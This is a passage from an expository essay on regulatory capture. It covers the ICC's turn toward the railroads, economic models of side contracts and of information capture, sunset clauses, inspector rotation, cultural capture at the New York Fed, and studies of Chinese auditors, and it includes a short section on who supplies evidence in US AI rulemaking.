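Huntington attributes the commission's shift to its need for political support. An agency needs allies to defend its budget, its powers and its existence. When farmers and shippers no longer provided enough support, the commission turned to the railroads.

The commission went so far as to endorse regulating trucking, even though it acknowledged in 1932 that shippers had almost no interest in regulating what truckers charged. The demand came mainly from the railroads, which wanted minimum rates rather than maximum ones. Congress gave the commission authority over trucking in 1935, although farm organizations and most truckers had opposed the idea.

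The railroads defended the ICC in return. In 1950 President Truman proposed giving more control over six regulatory commissions to chairmen he would appoint. Railroad witnesses and their allies dominated the Senate hearings. The Senate blocked the plan for the ICC by 66 votes to 13, but let nearly identical plans for four of the other five commissions take effect.

Some of the commission's friendliness toward the railroads came from Congress. A 1920 law ordered it to set rates that would give the railroads as a whole a fair return on their investment, so even an honest commission would have treated them better after that. Protecting railroads from trucks arguably served the same purpose. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the change came from capture and how much from the law.

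Huntington's explanation doesn't depend on age either. On his account, the commission was at its strongest as an ally of the public in the decade after 1906, when it was already 20 to 30 years old. It turned to the railroads for support when its old supporters weakened, and by 1952 the railroads were weakening too. The Supreme Court sided with the commission in about 93 percent of its cases from 1936 to 1940, but in only 74 percent from 1946 to 1950. Huntington thought the commission was declining because it had failed to find allies among the newer forms of transport. Congress abolished it in 1995.

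Huntington assumed that an agency has to adapt to survive. Boin, Kofman and colleagues point out in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* that public administration scholars have tended to assume this too, while research on other kinds of organizations suggests that adapting may not help and may even do harm.

### Promises that no court will enforce

According to Huntington's history, the truckers' national association accepted regulation only after the commission promised that a bureau independent of the railroad staff would enforce the new law. The commission broke that promise after the law had passed, when the truckers could no longer withdraw their support.

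In *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies*, Martimort (1999) models capture as the result of repeated dealings between a firm and an agency that want to hide something. The firm keeps its promises only if it has enough to lose from breaking them, whereas Laffont and Tirole assumed that the two can rely on each other.

As with the promise of jobs, the firm could save money by not delivering once the agency has kept quiet, but the agency would then report everything it found in later years. In a simple version of this reasoning, the firm keeps its promise if

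F ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × x(R − F)

Here F is what the favor costs the firm, R is what the agency's silence is worth to the firm, and x is the chance in any given year that the agency has proof to hide. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar the firm expects next year, which is lower if the relationship might end before then. The left side is the one-time gain from breaking the deal, and the right side is the stream of future gains the firm would lose.

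Suppose silence is worth $20 million to the firm, the agency has something to hide one year in four, and δ is 0.8. If each favor costs $10 million, the firm comes out $10 million ahead whenever the agency hides something, or $2.5 million a year on average. All the future years together are worth four times that, or $10 million. This equals what the firm would save by cheating once, so it cannot credibly promise a more expensive favor.

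The table shows how this limit changes with δ, if the firm has to spend $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit.

| Value today of next year's dollar (δ) | Most expensive credible favor | Its value to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (they deal only once) | none | none |
| 0.5 | $4.0m | $2.0m |
| 0.8 | $10.0m | $5.0m |
| 0.9 | $13.8m | $6.9m |
| Courts would enforce the deal | $20.0m | $10.0m |

When δ is 0.8, a firm with $20 million at stake can offer the agency only $5 million of benefit, as if its transfer cost had risen so that each dollar of benefit cost $4 instead of $2. Laffont and Tirole assumed a transfer cost, but Martimort offers a reason for it and ties it to the design of regulatory institutions, which can lengthen or shorten the relationship between firm and agency.

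Officials at a new agency may not know whether a firm's managers care enough about the future to keep their word. If the officials think the odds are even, they will value the promise of a $5 million favor at only $2.5 million. Years of smaller dealings, many of them harmless, can show that the managers are reliable, which raises the promise's value to nearly $5 million. A new agency may also not last, which lowers δ. Both problems shrink with time, so side contracts become easier to sustain.

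### Why old agencies may look rule-bound

In Martimort's model, a legislature that expects this cuts the agency's discretion as its relationship with the firm matures. In the example, a reward of $2.5 million for reporting the proof is enough to outbid the firm at first, but the legislature later has to pay $5 million. Cutting discretion makes less depend on the agency's report, so the firm has less at stake and the legislature can offer a smaller reward.

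A legislature that can plan many years ahead has another reason to leave the strictest rules for later. The prospect of a favor in year ten helps hold the firm to its promises in each of the previous nine years. Strict rules that reduce the stake in year ten therefore make all those promises less credible, whereas reducing it in year one affects only that year.

Bernstein takes an old agency's adherence to precedent as a sign that it has lost its energy and probably its independence. In Martimort's model, the same rigidity comes from rules the legislature imposes to guard against capture, and those rules may be working.

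Agencies can also become rigid without being captured. The economist Anthony Downs argued that agencies begin small and flexible and become rigid as they grow. According to AEI's summary of his work, this happens because officials look after their own power, prestige and job security, and organizations try to preserve themselves. A thick rule book is therefore little help in telling which explanation is right.

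### Agencies that changed direction

Following agencies over time would give better evidence, but for years few people did so. In *The Regulatory Process* (1961), Bernstein complained of a "conspicuous shortage of empirical studies" of what regulators do and achieve. His own theory spread without such studies, and by 1978 it had dominated discussions of regulatory problems, according to *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978).

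*A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast 1978) proposes that agencies can move into and out of capture as voters' interest changes. Politicians make an agency serve consumers while the issue affects how people vote. When voters lose interest, only the industry still rewards politicians, so the agency's policy shifts toward the industry. A captured agency can recover if voters become interested again, whereas Bernstein's theory, as Weingast reads it, treats the decline as permanent.

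He tested the theories using agencies' budgets. He argued that serving scattered consumers costs an agency more than serving an organized industry, so the budgets Congress approves should show whom Congress wants the agency to serve. He looked at consumer product safety, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. His theory fitted best in every case except the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which none of the theories explained.

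Weingast called his results tentative, and they are weak evidence about aging. His budget figures cover only three years for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and five for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Both agencies were new, so the figures can show that they did not start out captured, but not whether they became captured later. His 13 years of data on the Federal Trade Commission, which was created in 1914, are more useful. Budgets are also better evidence of what Congress wanted than of what an agency did with the money.

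The histories of individual agencies are harder to reconcile with a permanent decline. The Federal Trade Commission was 55 years old in 1969, when the American Bar Association and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's student investigators both published harsh reports on it. It became much more aggressive in the 1970s, until Congress restrained it in 1980. The FDA's powers grew sharply in 1962, when it was more than half a century old. The drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, and Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked.

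Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, the standard example of capture, began to let airlines compete on fares and routes when it was about 40 years old. The economist Alfred Kahn, its chairman in the late 1970s, made the change. Congress then deregulated the industry and set a date for closing the board.

These cases are famous partly because they are unusual, so we cannot infer from them how many old agencies stayed friendly to industry without attracting attention. But they suggest that an agency's age matters mainly because public attention tends to fade, and that a scandal or a change in politics can bring it back.

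### Putting an end date on an agency

Under a sunset clause, an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, and Texas followed a year later. Texas usually reviews an agency every 12 years.

An end date makes a firm's promises less credible, but mostly when the date is close. In the example with δ at 0.8, the firm's future dealings with the agency are worth $10 million. If a review next year has an even chance of closing the agency, they are worth $5 million, and the firm can't credibly promise a favor that costs more than that. If the same review is ten years away and favors stay the same until then, it reduces their value by only about $0.7 million.

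More frequent reviews would do more to prevent side contracts, but staff who may soon lose their jobs have less reason to spend years learning about an industry, and the best of them may leave. The agency also has to spend time defending itself at each review.

Sunset reviews could even favor captured agencies. An industry that likes its regulator will defend it, as the railroads did in 1950, while an industry with a strict regulator will ask the legislature to let the agency expire. The public may not be paying attention in either case. The Civil Aeronautics Board did close on schedule at the start of 1985, but the politics of airline regulation had already changed by the time Congress set that date.

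A periodic review that doesn't threaten the agency's existence avoids some of these problems. For example, outside experts could recheck a sample of the cases in which the agency reported finding nothing. This would bring back some scrutiny without waiting for a scandal, and the agency would keep its experienced staff. But the reviewers would need to understand the industry, and many people who understand it have worked in it.

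### Moving the people instead

Governments can also shorten the relationship by replacing officials while keeping the agency. *Political Stabilization by an Independent Regulator* compares a regulator who leaves whenever voters elect a new government with one who stays regardless. The choice affects which deals an interest group can make, because a firm can expect less time with a regulator who may be gone after the next election. Huntington's *The ICC Re-examined* defends a similar idea, his proposal to move the ICC's regulatory work into the Department of Commerce under the secretary's general guidance. The risk is that politicians can more easily pressure officials whom they can easily replace.

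Rotating inspectors is less drastic. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida. After allowing for differences in inspectors' strictness, they found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit.

In a 2014 version of the study, Jin and Lee ruled out capture, in which inspectors go easy on people they know, as the explanation for this pattern. They concluded that inspectors pay closer attention the first time they see a restaurant, and that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things. Rotation can therefore improve inspections even where nobody is corrupt, and a fall in reported violations over a long relationship does not prove capture.

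Rotating officials does little about rewards that other officials can see, such as the jobs in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, where a different official already handles each case. It is more useful against private understandings between one inspector and one manager.

It also loses what inspectors have learned, such as the Gujarat officials' knowledge of which plants were likely to be the dirtiest. A new inspector can learn a restaurant kitchen in one visit but may need years to learn a chemical plant or a nuclear reactor, and until then will have to rely on the company to explain how it works.

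## Can dependence on industry for information capture an agency?

An inspector who relies on a company to explain its own plant may end up serving the company without getting anything in return. Bribes, jobs and political support give officials a reason to distort what they know, but when an industry selects the evidence officials see, they can decide honestly and still favor the industry.

### A free study

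*A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes an agency that accepts a company's study to save the cost of doing its own. The model has the same three tiers as Laffont and Tirole's, but the information is soft. The government can see whether the agency has delivered a study, but not how good it is or who did the work.

Suppose the government buys a product from a company whose costs are equally likely to be $20 or $24 a unit. At a price of p dollars, the public would want 100 − p million units. A low-cost company can claim high costs and keep an extra $4 a unit. To make this less profitable, the government buys less from a company that claims high costs, and cuts back most when a study suggests the claim is false.

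The agency can spend $1 million to produce a study that is right 80 percent of the time, and the government pays it $1 million for delivering a study. The company then offers the agency a study that is right only two-thirds of the time. The agency passes it on and keeps the $1 million. In the table, we assume that the government knows how accurate the study is likely to be.

| What the government has to go on | Average rent of a low-cost company | Government's average loss |
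|---|---|---|
| No study and no agency | $288m | $148m |
| The company's study | $280m | $147m |
| The agency's own study | $252m | $140m |

The last column shows how much worse off the government is than if it knew the company's costs, including what it pays the agency. A low-cost company would prefer that the government had no study. It offers one only because the agency would otherwise produce a better one.

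In Laffont and Tirole's model, the company must reward the agency for hiding proof, whereas the agency in Agrell and Gautier's model has no proof to hide. Both sides gain as soon as the agency forwards the company's study, so neither has to trust the other's promises, and an investigator looking for a side contract would find none. Rewarding the agency for its reports doesn't solve the problem, because the agency also collects the reward when it forwards the company's study.

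The government could instead pay the agency only when its study is right, which the government can check because the contract the company chooses reveals its true costs. The agency's own study is right about 13 percentage points more often than the company's, so a reward of $7.5 million would make it worthwhile for the agency to spend $1 million on its own study. But the company would then have a reason to bribe the agency. If the company must spend $2 to give the agency $1 of benefit, the necessary reward rises to $22.5 million and the government's average loss to $157 million, so the government does better to tolerate soft capture.

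Agrell and Gautier expect governments to let an agency rely on a company's information when that information is fairly accurate and nearly as good as the agency's own. A company that can choose how accurate to be will therefore be just accurate enough to avoid closer scrutiny. This means a more capable agency gets better information from industry, even if it never carries out a study itself.

Real agencies often start from information that industry produces. In 1974, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulated vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. Companies spent less than $280 million, according to a congressional report that Agrell and Gautier cite. The consultants may still have been honest, since companies often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to.

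In Sweden, the government asked the electricity regulator for rules on service quality, and in 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme written by the industry's association. Parliament later pressed for independent rules, but the regulator's proposal borrowed the industry scheme's structure and customer payment amounts. At the European level, grid operators began drafting a common technical code in July 2009, but the agency responsible for it was not due to start work until March 2011.

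### Too much information

An agency can also receive more information than it can use. US law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and a court may overturn a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. But the law does little to make anyone keep their submissions short or relevant, so companies have a reason to raise every point they can, and agencies have a reason to answer at length.

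In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure" and argues that it lets well-funded groups gain control of decisions by wearing everyone else down. An environmental group with two scientists cannot keep up with thousands of pages of engineering data, so it drops out. Agency staff then hear mainly from industry, and nobody helps them tell which of its points matter.

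Wagner thinks dependence on industry for information can capture an agency even if officials are determined to resist industry and companies are not trying to manipulate them. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so by their standard an unplanned flood of information would bias an agency without capturing it.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) looked for such imbalances in 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. They chose the EPA partly because it has a reputation for resisting bribes, cozy relationships and the revolving door. Before proposing a rule, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, such as calls, letters and meetings, and an average of less than one with public interest groups.

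Wagner and colleagues quote, from earlier research, a company official who spent about nine months leading an effort to write a 300-page draft regulation and submitted it before the EPA had really begun its own work. An EPA official said that without industry's help the agency would write ridiculous rules, because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

After the EPA published a proposal, industry sent an average of 35 comments and public interest groups sent 2.4. Public interest groups sent none on more than half the rules. Of the significant changes the EPA then made, 83 percent weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

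These figures are better evidence that critics were absent than that industry overwhelmed the EPA. Roughly half of industry's contacts before a proposal came from the EPA's formal requests for information, and an average of 39 comments per rule is not many, although some were probably long. The study also couldn't distinguish large changes from small ones, and the people who classified the changes often disagreed. The EPA may have corrected real mistakes, or started with strict proposals because it expected to compromise.

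Public interest groups were active in the courts. The EPA issued 73 percent of the rules under court-ordered deadlines, which Wagner and colleagues believe resulted mostly or entirely from those groups' lawsuits. The lawsuits forced the agency to act, but they may also have made it more dependent on industry by leaving it less time to gather its own information.

### Who brings evidence on AI rules?

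Critics of AI companies also worry about information capture, because the companies know far more about their systems than regulators do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested one part of this concern. If companies were using public comments to dominate the evidence, their comments should contain more of it than other people's.

The researchers found 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from 10 US federal agencies, that had led to a government response. They left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. This left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited. In a test, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations that people had marked by hand.

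In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which cited mostly websites.

The gap between industry and its critics is smaller than this suggests, because trade associations often speak for companies. The associations cited more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government documents as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave the formal arguments to their associations.

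Many organizations cited their own work, and businesses did so no more often than others. Thirty-eight organizations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, made 55 percent of these self-citations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture AI policy through public comments alone. This result is narrow because a company's internal test results may influence an agency more than a dozen published papers and yet not be cited. The study also could not observe private meetings, where the EPA had much of its contact with industry, or measure whether the comments changed any decisions.

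### When only the industry understands the industry

More staff and shorter comments will not help much if nearly everyone who understands a subject works in the industry. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a legislature deciding whether to give an agency power over a firm in such an industry. The agency can learn what different policies would do only by watching how the firm regulates itself. In the model, as the subject becomes more complex, regulation moves closer to what the firm wants.

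A stricter agency does not necessarily solve this. Suppose a bank could develop a better way to measure the risk of its loans. The bank can safely show the method to an agency that shares its aims. But an agency that wants much tighter limits may use the method to impose them, which gives the bank less reason to develop it. McCarty finds that firms invest less in regulating themselves when the agency's aims differ from theirs.

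This gives legislators a reason to leave the most complex industries unregulated. Suppose an agency costs $20 million a year. In a simple industry, it prevents $100 million of harm. In a complex one, it mostly approves what the firms would have done anyway and prevents only $10 million. The legislature is then better off without an agency in the complex industry, especially if having one would discourage the firms from regulating themselves. But if the potential harm is large enough, an agency that prevents even a small part of it is worth its cost.

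Legislators can also change how complex an industry is or how much the agency knows. *Complexity, capacity, and capture* (2013) describes both options in the debate that followed the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks, separate ordinary banking from investment banking and limit which financial products banks could sell. Others wanted to keep the industry's structure and strengthen the agencies. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress mostly chose to strengthen the agencies. Breaking up the banks might have made them easier to supervise, but critics argued that it would restrict credit and innovation.

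### Depending on permission to look

An agency with excellent experts may still need a company's permission to see its plant, records or products. If the company can refuse future visits, the agency has a reason to soften its report. An agency that does this knows the truth, unlike one that relies on a company's study, and chooses to say less. But it may do so for the public's sake, to keep the access it needs to continue inspecting.

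Suppose a frank report leads to repairs that prevent $5 million of harm, while a softened report prevents $2 million. The agency cares only about preventing harm, and values each dollar of harm prevented next year at 80 cents today. If a frank report always ends the agency's access to industry information, frankness is worth $5 million, while softening the report every year is worth $10 million. An honest agency will therefore soften its reports. It will be frank only if the chance of losing access after each frank report is below 37.5 percent.

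If the agency had a legal right to enter, it could be frank every year, which would be worth $25 million. Without that right, the company doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the agency can work out the consequences of being frank. Government institutes that test AI models face a similar choice when they depend on developers for access.

The closest real example is an experiment in Gujarat, where auditors reported more truthfully under rules that stopped plants from choosing and paying them. The auditors had depended on the plants for money as well as access, so the experiment doesn't show how much access matters by itself.

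A company is less able to keep out an agency whose approval it needs. For example, a drug company that refuses an inspection may be unable to sell its drug.

### Learning or capture?

Agencies should still listen to industry. Companies know which valves will fail and which deadlines are impossible, so an agency that ignored them would write worse rules. Even the agency in the soft capture example, which does no research, leaves the government $1 million better off than having no agency would.

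We can therefore infer little from whether a company liked the decision. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, accepts that an agency can adopt a policy that industry favors without ignoring the public interest. But he argues that we should presume capture if an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated companies propose. Such a pattern is a reasonable basis for an investigation, but Carpenter and Moss warn against treating a plausible case of capture as a proven one.

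A better test is to ask what the agency would have decided if it had known everything the company knew. Industry's information helps the agency learn if it moves the actual decision closer to that decision, and contributes to capture if the company selects it to move the actual decision further away. Nobody can observe what a fully informed agency would have decided, but later evidence can help. Honest estimates should be too high about as often as they are too low. If an industry's cost estimates are nearly always too high and the agency never adjusts for this, the agency is probably not just learning from the industry.

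### How agencies can depend less on industry

Agencies can hire their own experts to check industry's studies and to make the threat of an independent study credible. But experts are expensive, and those who come from the industry may share its outlook. An agency's staff may also not keep up with its workload. Between 1971 and 2004, according to Agrell and Gautier, the number of workers OSHA covered doubled to about 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100.

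It also helps if officials are hard to persuade. Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, argues that an agency whose policy preferences differ from those of political leaders can sometimes prompt outsiders to produce better information than the leaders could get. A company may run a larger trial to convince a skeptical drug regulator than to convince a friendly minister. But if the regulator is so skeptical that no trial would persuade it, the company has no reason to run one. McCarty's model points to a similar risk, that firms may stop developing knowledge an agency would use against them.

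Legal powers to demand data and enter premises limit companies' control over what they reveal. These powers work best when the agency knows what to ask for. Otherwise a company can comply by sending so many documents that the agency struggles to find the important ones. The law could require companies to provide an accurate summary and punish them for leaving out unfavorable results.

Governments can also pay for independent research, perhaps through a levy on the industry. The companies should have no say in who gets the money, as with the common fund that paid Gujarat's auditors. Independent researchers may still need the companies' data, so a research fund is more useful alongside a legal power to obtain that data.

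Wagner proposes that courts defer more to an agency when all the affected groups have participated vigorously in writing a rule, which would give the agency a reason to keep its proposals simple enough for them to follow. Wagner also suggests letting expert staff draft an early version without pressure from interest groups or the threat of a lawsuit.

She would also make companies compete. A manufacturer that has already installed a cheap filter can gain by showing that its rivals exaggerate the cost of cleaner air. This gives the agency a free expert critic, but only where companies' interests differ. If a rule would cost every company money, none has much reason to correct the others.

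## Can shared identity and social ties capture an agency?

Officials who have all the facts about an industry still have to decide whose interpretation to believe. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that they tend to believe people they identify with, look up to or meet often, which he calls cultural capture. Officials may receive nothing from the industry and sincerely think its position serves the public.

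Kwak opens with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992, claiming its credit card late fees broke state law. During the case, the federal agency that supervises national banks proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under federal law, that meant Citibank had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won.

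Kwak accepts that the agency may have read the statute correctly, and that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules might make credit cheaper. But in the two decades before the financial crisis, federal agencies generally sided with the financial industry in disputes like this one, and he wants to explain why.

### Whom regulators believe

People favor members of their own group even when the group means very little. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. Before 2010, the main federal bank regulators looked after the economy, the deposit insurance fund or the soundness of the banks, and no federal agency had protecting bank customers as its main task, so people who wanted to defend consumers rarely joined these regulators. Kwak thinks those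 who did join came to see themselves as stewards of an efficient financial system, or identified with bankers.

This attitude outlasted the crisis. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive there introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the agency that regulated the bank.

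Status also affects whom people listen to. In another experiment, players offered more money to people whom researchers had labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Before 2008, finance had both wealth and academic prestige. Regulators had to decide whether to let banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. The old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The models had little practical testing behind them, but famous economists supported the theory, and an official who could not follow the mathematics could still see who supported each side.

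Finally, people find it harder to act against someone they meet regularly. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they worked faster when productive colleagues could see them from behind, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, described a similar pressure on bank supervisors, who tended to work with a bank to solve problems instead of enforcing the rules.

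Consumer groups could build the same relationships, but few can afford to visit an agency every month. In early 2011, the chairman of the US derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90 percent of its 475 meetings over the previous five months were with large institutions and corporations.

Cultural capture would be harder to prevent than the bribery in Laffont and Tirole's model, because a legislature can win over a bribed official by offering more money, but not an official who thinks the bank is right. Both can also influence the same official. Someone who hopes for a job at a bank can favor it with a clear conscience if they believe that free markets are good for ordinary people.

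It is less clear that this meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires the industry to act intentionally. Companies do sometimes court officials. In December 2010, while the Federal Communications Commission was writing rules for internet traffic, AT&T sent it 1,530 cupcakes. But a regulator and a banker who went to the same law school may trust each other without any such effort. Kwak concedes that cultural capture will not always meet the strict definition.

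### Three weeks at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, investigated its own failures after the financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, gave David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, unlimited access to its staff. According to ProPublica, Beim interviewed dozens of employees with the help of eight senior staff members and wrote a confidential 27-page report. The commission investigating the crisis released the report in 2011.

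Several employees told Beim that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. Some complained that the staff responsible for a particular bank tried to control other examiners' access to it. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." According to This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra*, he was talking about himself and his team. Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, but he refused.

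The employees had reason to be frank because they expected the report to stay secret. But they were looking back on a disaster, and Beim had no similar agency to compare with theirs. He also found that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who weakened their findings through layers of review. A timid bureaucracy could be lenient with banks even if its staff felt no loyalty to them.

Beim advised the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts and to assess employees on their "willingness to contradict me". In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow the rules, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no policy for handling conflicts of interest. In a 40-minute meeting that she secretly recorded, her boss repeatedly tried to persuade her to change that conclusion. She refused, and a week later, after seven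 months in the job, she was fired. The New York Fed says it fired her only because of her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

Segarra's recordings also cover a deal in which Goldman helped a Spanish bank, Santander, appear to have more capital. Michael Silva, who headed the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called it "legal but shady". After the team questioned Goldman, one examiner suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions were not necessarily a criticism, so that it would keep disclosing such deals. This sounds like deference, since the law already required Goldman to provide information on request. But the team may have held back partly because it had no legal grounds to stop the deal. Silva had told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel did not want him to claim powers the Fed didn't have.

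### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure identification directly. They surveyed 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank, where both researchers worked, and at the Dutch financial markets authority. The supervisors rated statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult". They also rated their own job performance as they thought their boss would judge it.

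Supervisors who had spent longer in the industry identified with it more. Those who identified with it more rated their performance slightly lower. Supervisors whose identification was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between supervisors, rated their performance 0.17 standard deviations lower on average, or about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale.

The drop was about 0.37 standard deviations for supervisors who identified with their own profession much less than average, but close to zero for those who identified with it much more than average. Supervisors can apparently feel close to bankers without doing a worse job if they also identify strongly with their own profession.

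This is weak evidence of capture. Before adjustments, identification with the industry was almost unrelated to performance. The link appears only in comparisons of supervisors with similar attachments to their profession and employer. The performance measure is also only loosely related to the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations, and it doesn't measure leniency. If a boss is captured too, as the New York Fed's critics alleged, a lenient supervisor may get a higher rating than a strict one.

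### What if the industry is right?

Regulators may share an industry's view because it is correct, or because they took the same courses as people in the industry. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the global financial system less stable. A senior Federal Reserve official and a former Treasury secretary strongly criticized him, and policy did not change. His critics might have absorbed Wall Street's outlook or been applying what they had learned as economists.

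The financial crisis doesn't show that regulators were culturally captured, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. Kwak doubts that the crisis was a fluke, but he admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, since people who hold a belief for social reasons can usually also give respectable arguments for it.

This theory may be too flexible, because a critic can find some social influence to fit almost any lenient decision. Kwak says that identity, status and relationships can overlap, and that regulators are open to other biases too. Wallach warns that an accusation of capture can also let the accuser avoid showing that the policy was wrong.

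Better evidence would come from comparing examiners who review the same cases but have different social ties to the bank. Suppose resident examiners, who have been stationed at a bank for years, review 100 of its loans and approve 70. Examiners with the same training who have never dealt with the bank review the same files and approve only 50, all of them among those 70. Training can't explain the gap, although the resident examiners may know something useful that isn't in the files. The agency could then follow the 20 loans that only the resident examiners approved. If these default no more often than the loans both groups approved, the resident examiners probably had better information. If they default much more often, familiarity probably made the resident examiners too lenient.

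Researchers could also show officials the same argument attributed to different groups. If officials find it convincing when it is attributed to a bank but not to a consumer group, they are responding to the source as well as the content.

### Auditors in their hometowns

The closest real comparison comes from government auditors in China. Each province has a chief auditor who oversees audits of its cities, and the government often moves these officials. *Hometown Ties and the Quality of Government Monitoring* (Chu, Fisman and colleagues, 2021) uses these moves to compare audits of the same city under chief auditors who were born there and chief auditors who were not. In 277 cities between 2006 and 2016, audits found 38 percent less questionable spending when the chief auditor was born in the city.

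A correct view of accounting should not depend on where an auditor was born. Chu and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the gap arose because city officials behaved better under a local auditor, whom they expected to know where to look. The gap was just as large in an auditor's first year, when the audits covered projects that officials had planned before they could have known who would check them. State-owned companies also manipulated their reported earnings more when the chief auditor came from their city, although fear of a well-informed auditor should have made them more careful.

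This is much stronger evidence that personal ties lead to leniency than the Dutch survey provides. It does not show that the leniency is cultural, though, because Chu and colleagues can't tell whether auditors sympathized with people from their hometown or traded favors with them. The study also covers officials who monitor other parts of the government, and a regulator's ties to private companies may work differently.

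### Have any remedies worked?

Rotating officials is the most familiar remedy, but the New York Fed already tried to move its examiners every few years. If capture can set in within three weeks, that is far too slow. Rotation also does little about ties officials bring to the job. The Chinese auditors were lenient from the start, so a rule against hometown assignments would have been more useful than a shorter term.

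Rotation may work better against ties that form on the job. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 private audits of suppliers and found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same supplier before. As in Jin and Lee's study of restaurant inspections, the reason may be that new auditors pay closer attention, rather than that returning auditors have formed ties. Veltrop and de Haan see no support for rotation in their survey because, they say, identification with the industry does not depend on time at the agency, but their figures show slightly more identification among supervisors who had served longer.

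Another proposal is to recruit people from more varied backgrounds. In a study of private audits, Short and colleagues found that all-male teams reported fewer violations than teams that included women. This gives some support for mixed teams, but the study was not a controlled experiment, and it provides little evidence about mixing professional backgrounds, such as former bankers with former consumer advocates.

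Kwak also suggests appointing permanent devil's advocates to challenge an agency's assumptions. He cites an experiment in which people playing opponents in a lawsuit had to list the weaknesses in their own case. This removed their bias toward their own side and made them more willing to settle. But nobody in that experiment had to challenge a boss. Segarra told her boss that she would accept being overruled after she had submitted her findings. An agency could at least record a dissenter's conclusion before anyone overrules it and give the dissenter a separate manager.

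Veltrop and de Haan instead propose strengthening supervisors' professional identity through training courses and professional associations. Their survey suggests this might help, but they did not test either measure. Supervisors who already had a strong professional identity may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

The remedy with the best evidence is to change whom the officials answer to. In the Chinese audits, a more powerful provincial department took charge whenever a city's mayor or party secretary left office, and the hometown gap then shrank by nearly half. *Audit Centralization and Audit Quality* examines a 2016 pilot in which six provinces took control of the budgets and staffing of city audit offices. Compared with offices in other provinces, these offices detected over 50 percent more suspicious spending. Detection improved even in cities that kept the same auditors,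 apparently because the auditors had better incentives and more resources. This suggests that an agency can become stricter without replacing its staff, though it does not show that the auditors' social ties weakened. Provincial control might have left the auditors less independent of the province or with less local knowledge, but any such losses did not prevent the increase in detection.

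## Can threats and political orders do what favors do?

Stronger provincial control made China's city auditors stricter, but superiors can also use such control to make officials more lenient. An interest group can therefore get its way by persuading the officials' superior. It can also threaten the officials themselves. Either way, officials may give in to a group they neither like nor believe.

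### Silver or lead

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) takes its title from the choice Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials between silver and lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. Its model also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns. The same reasoning applies to budget cuts and dismissals, which most regulators have more reason to fear.

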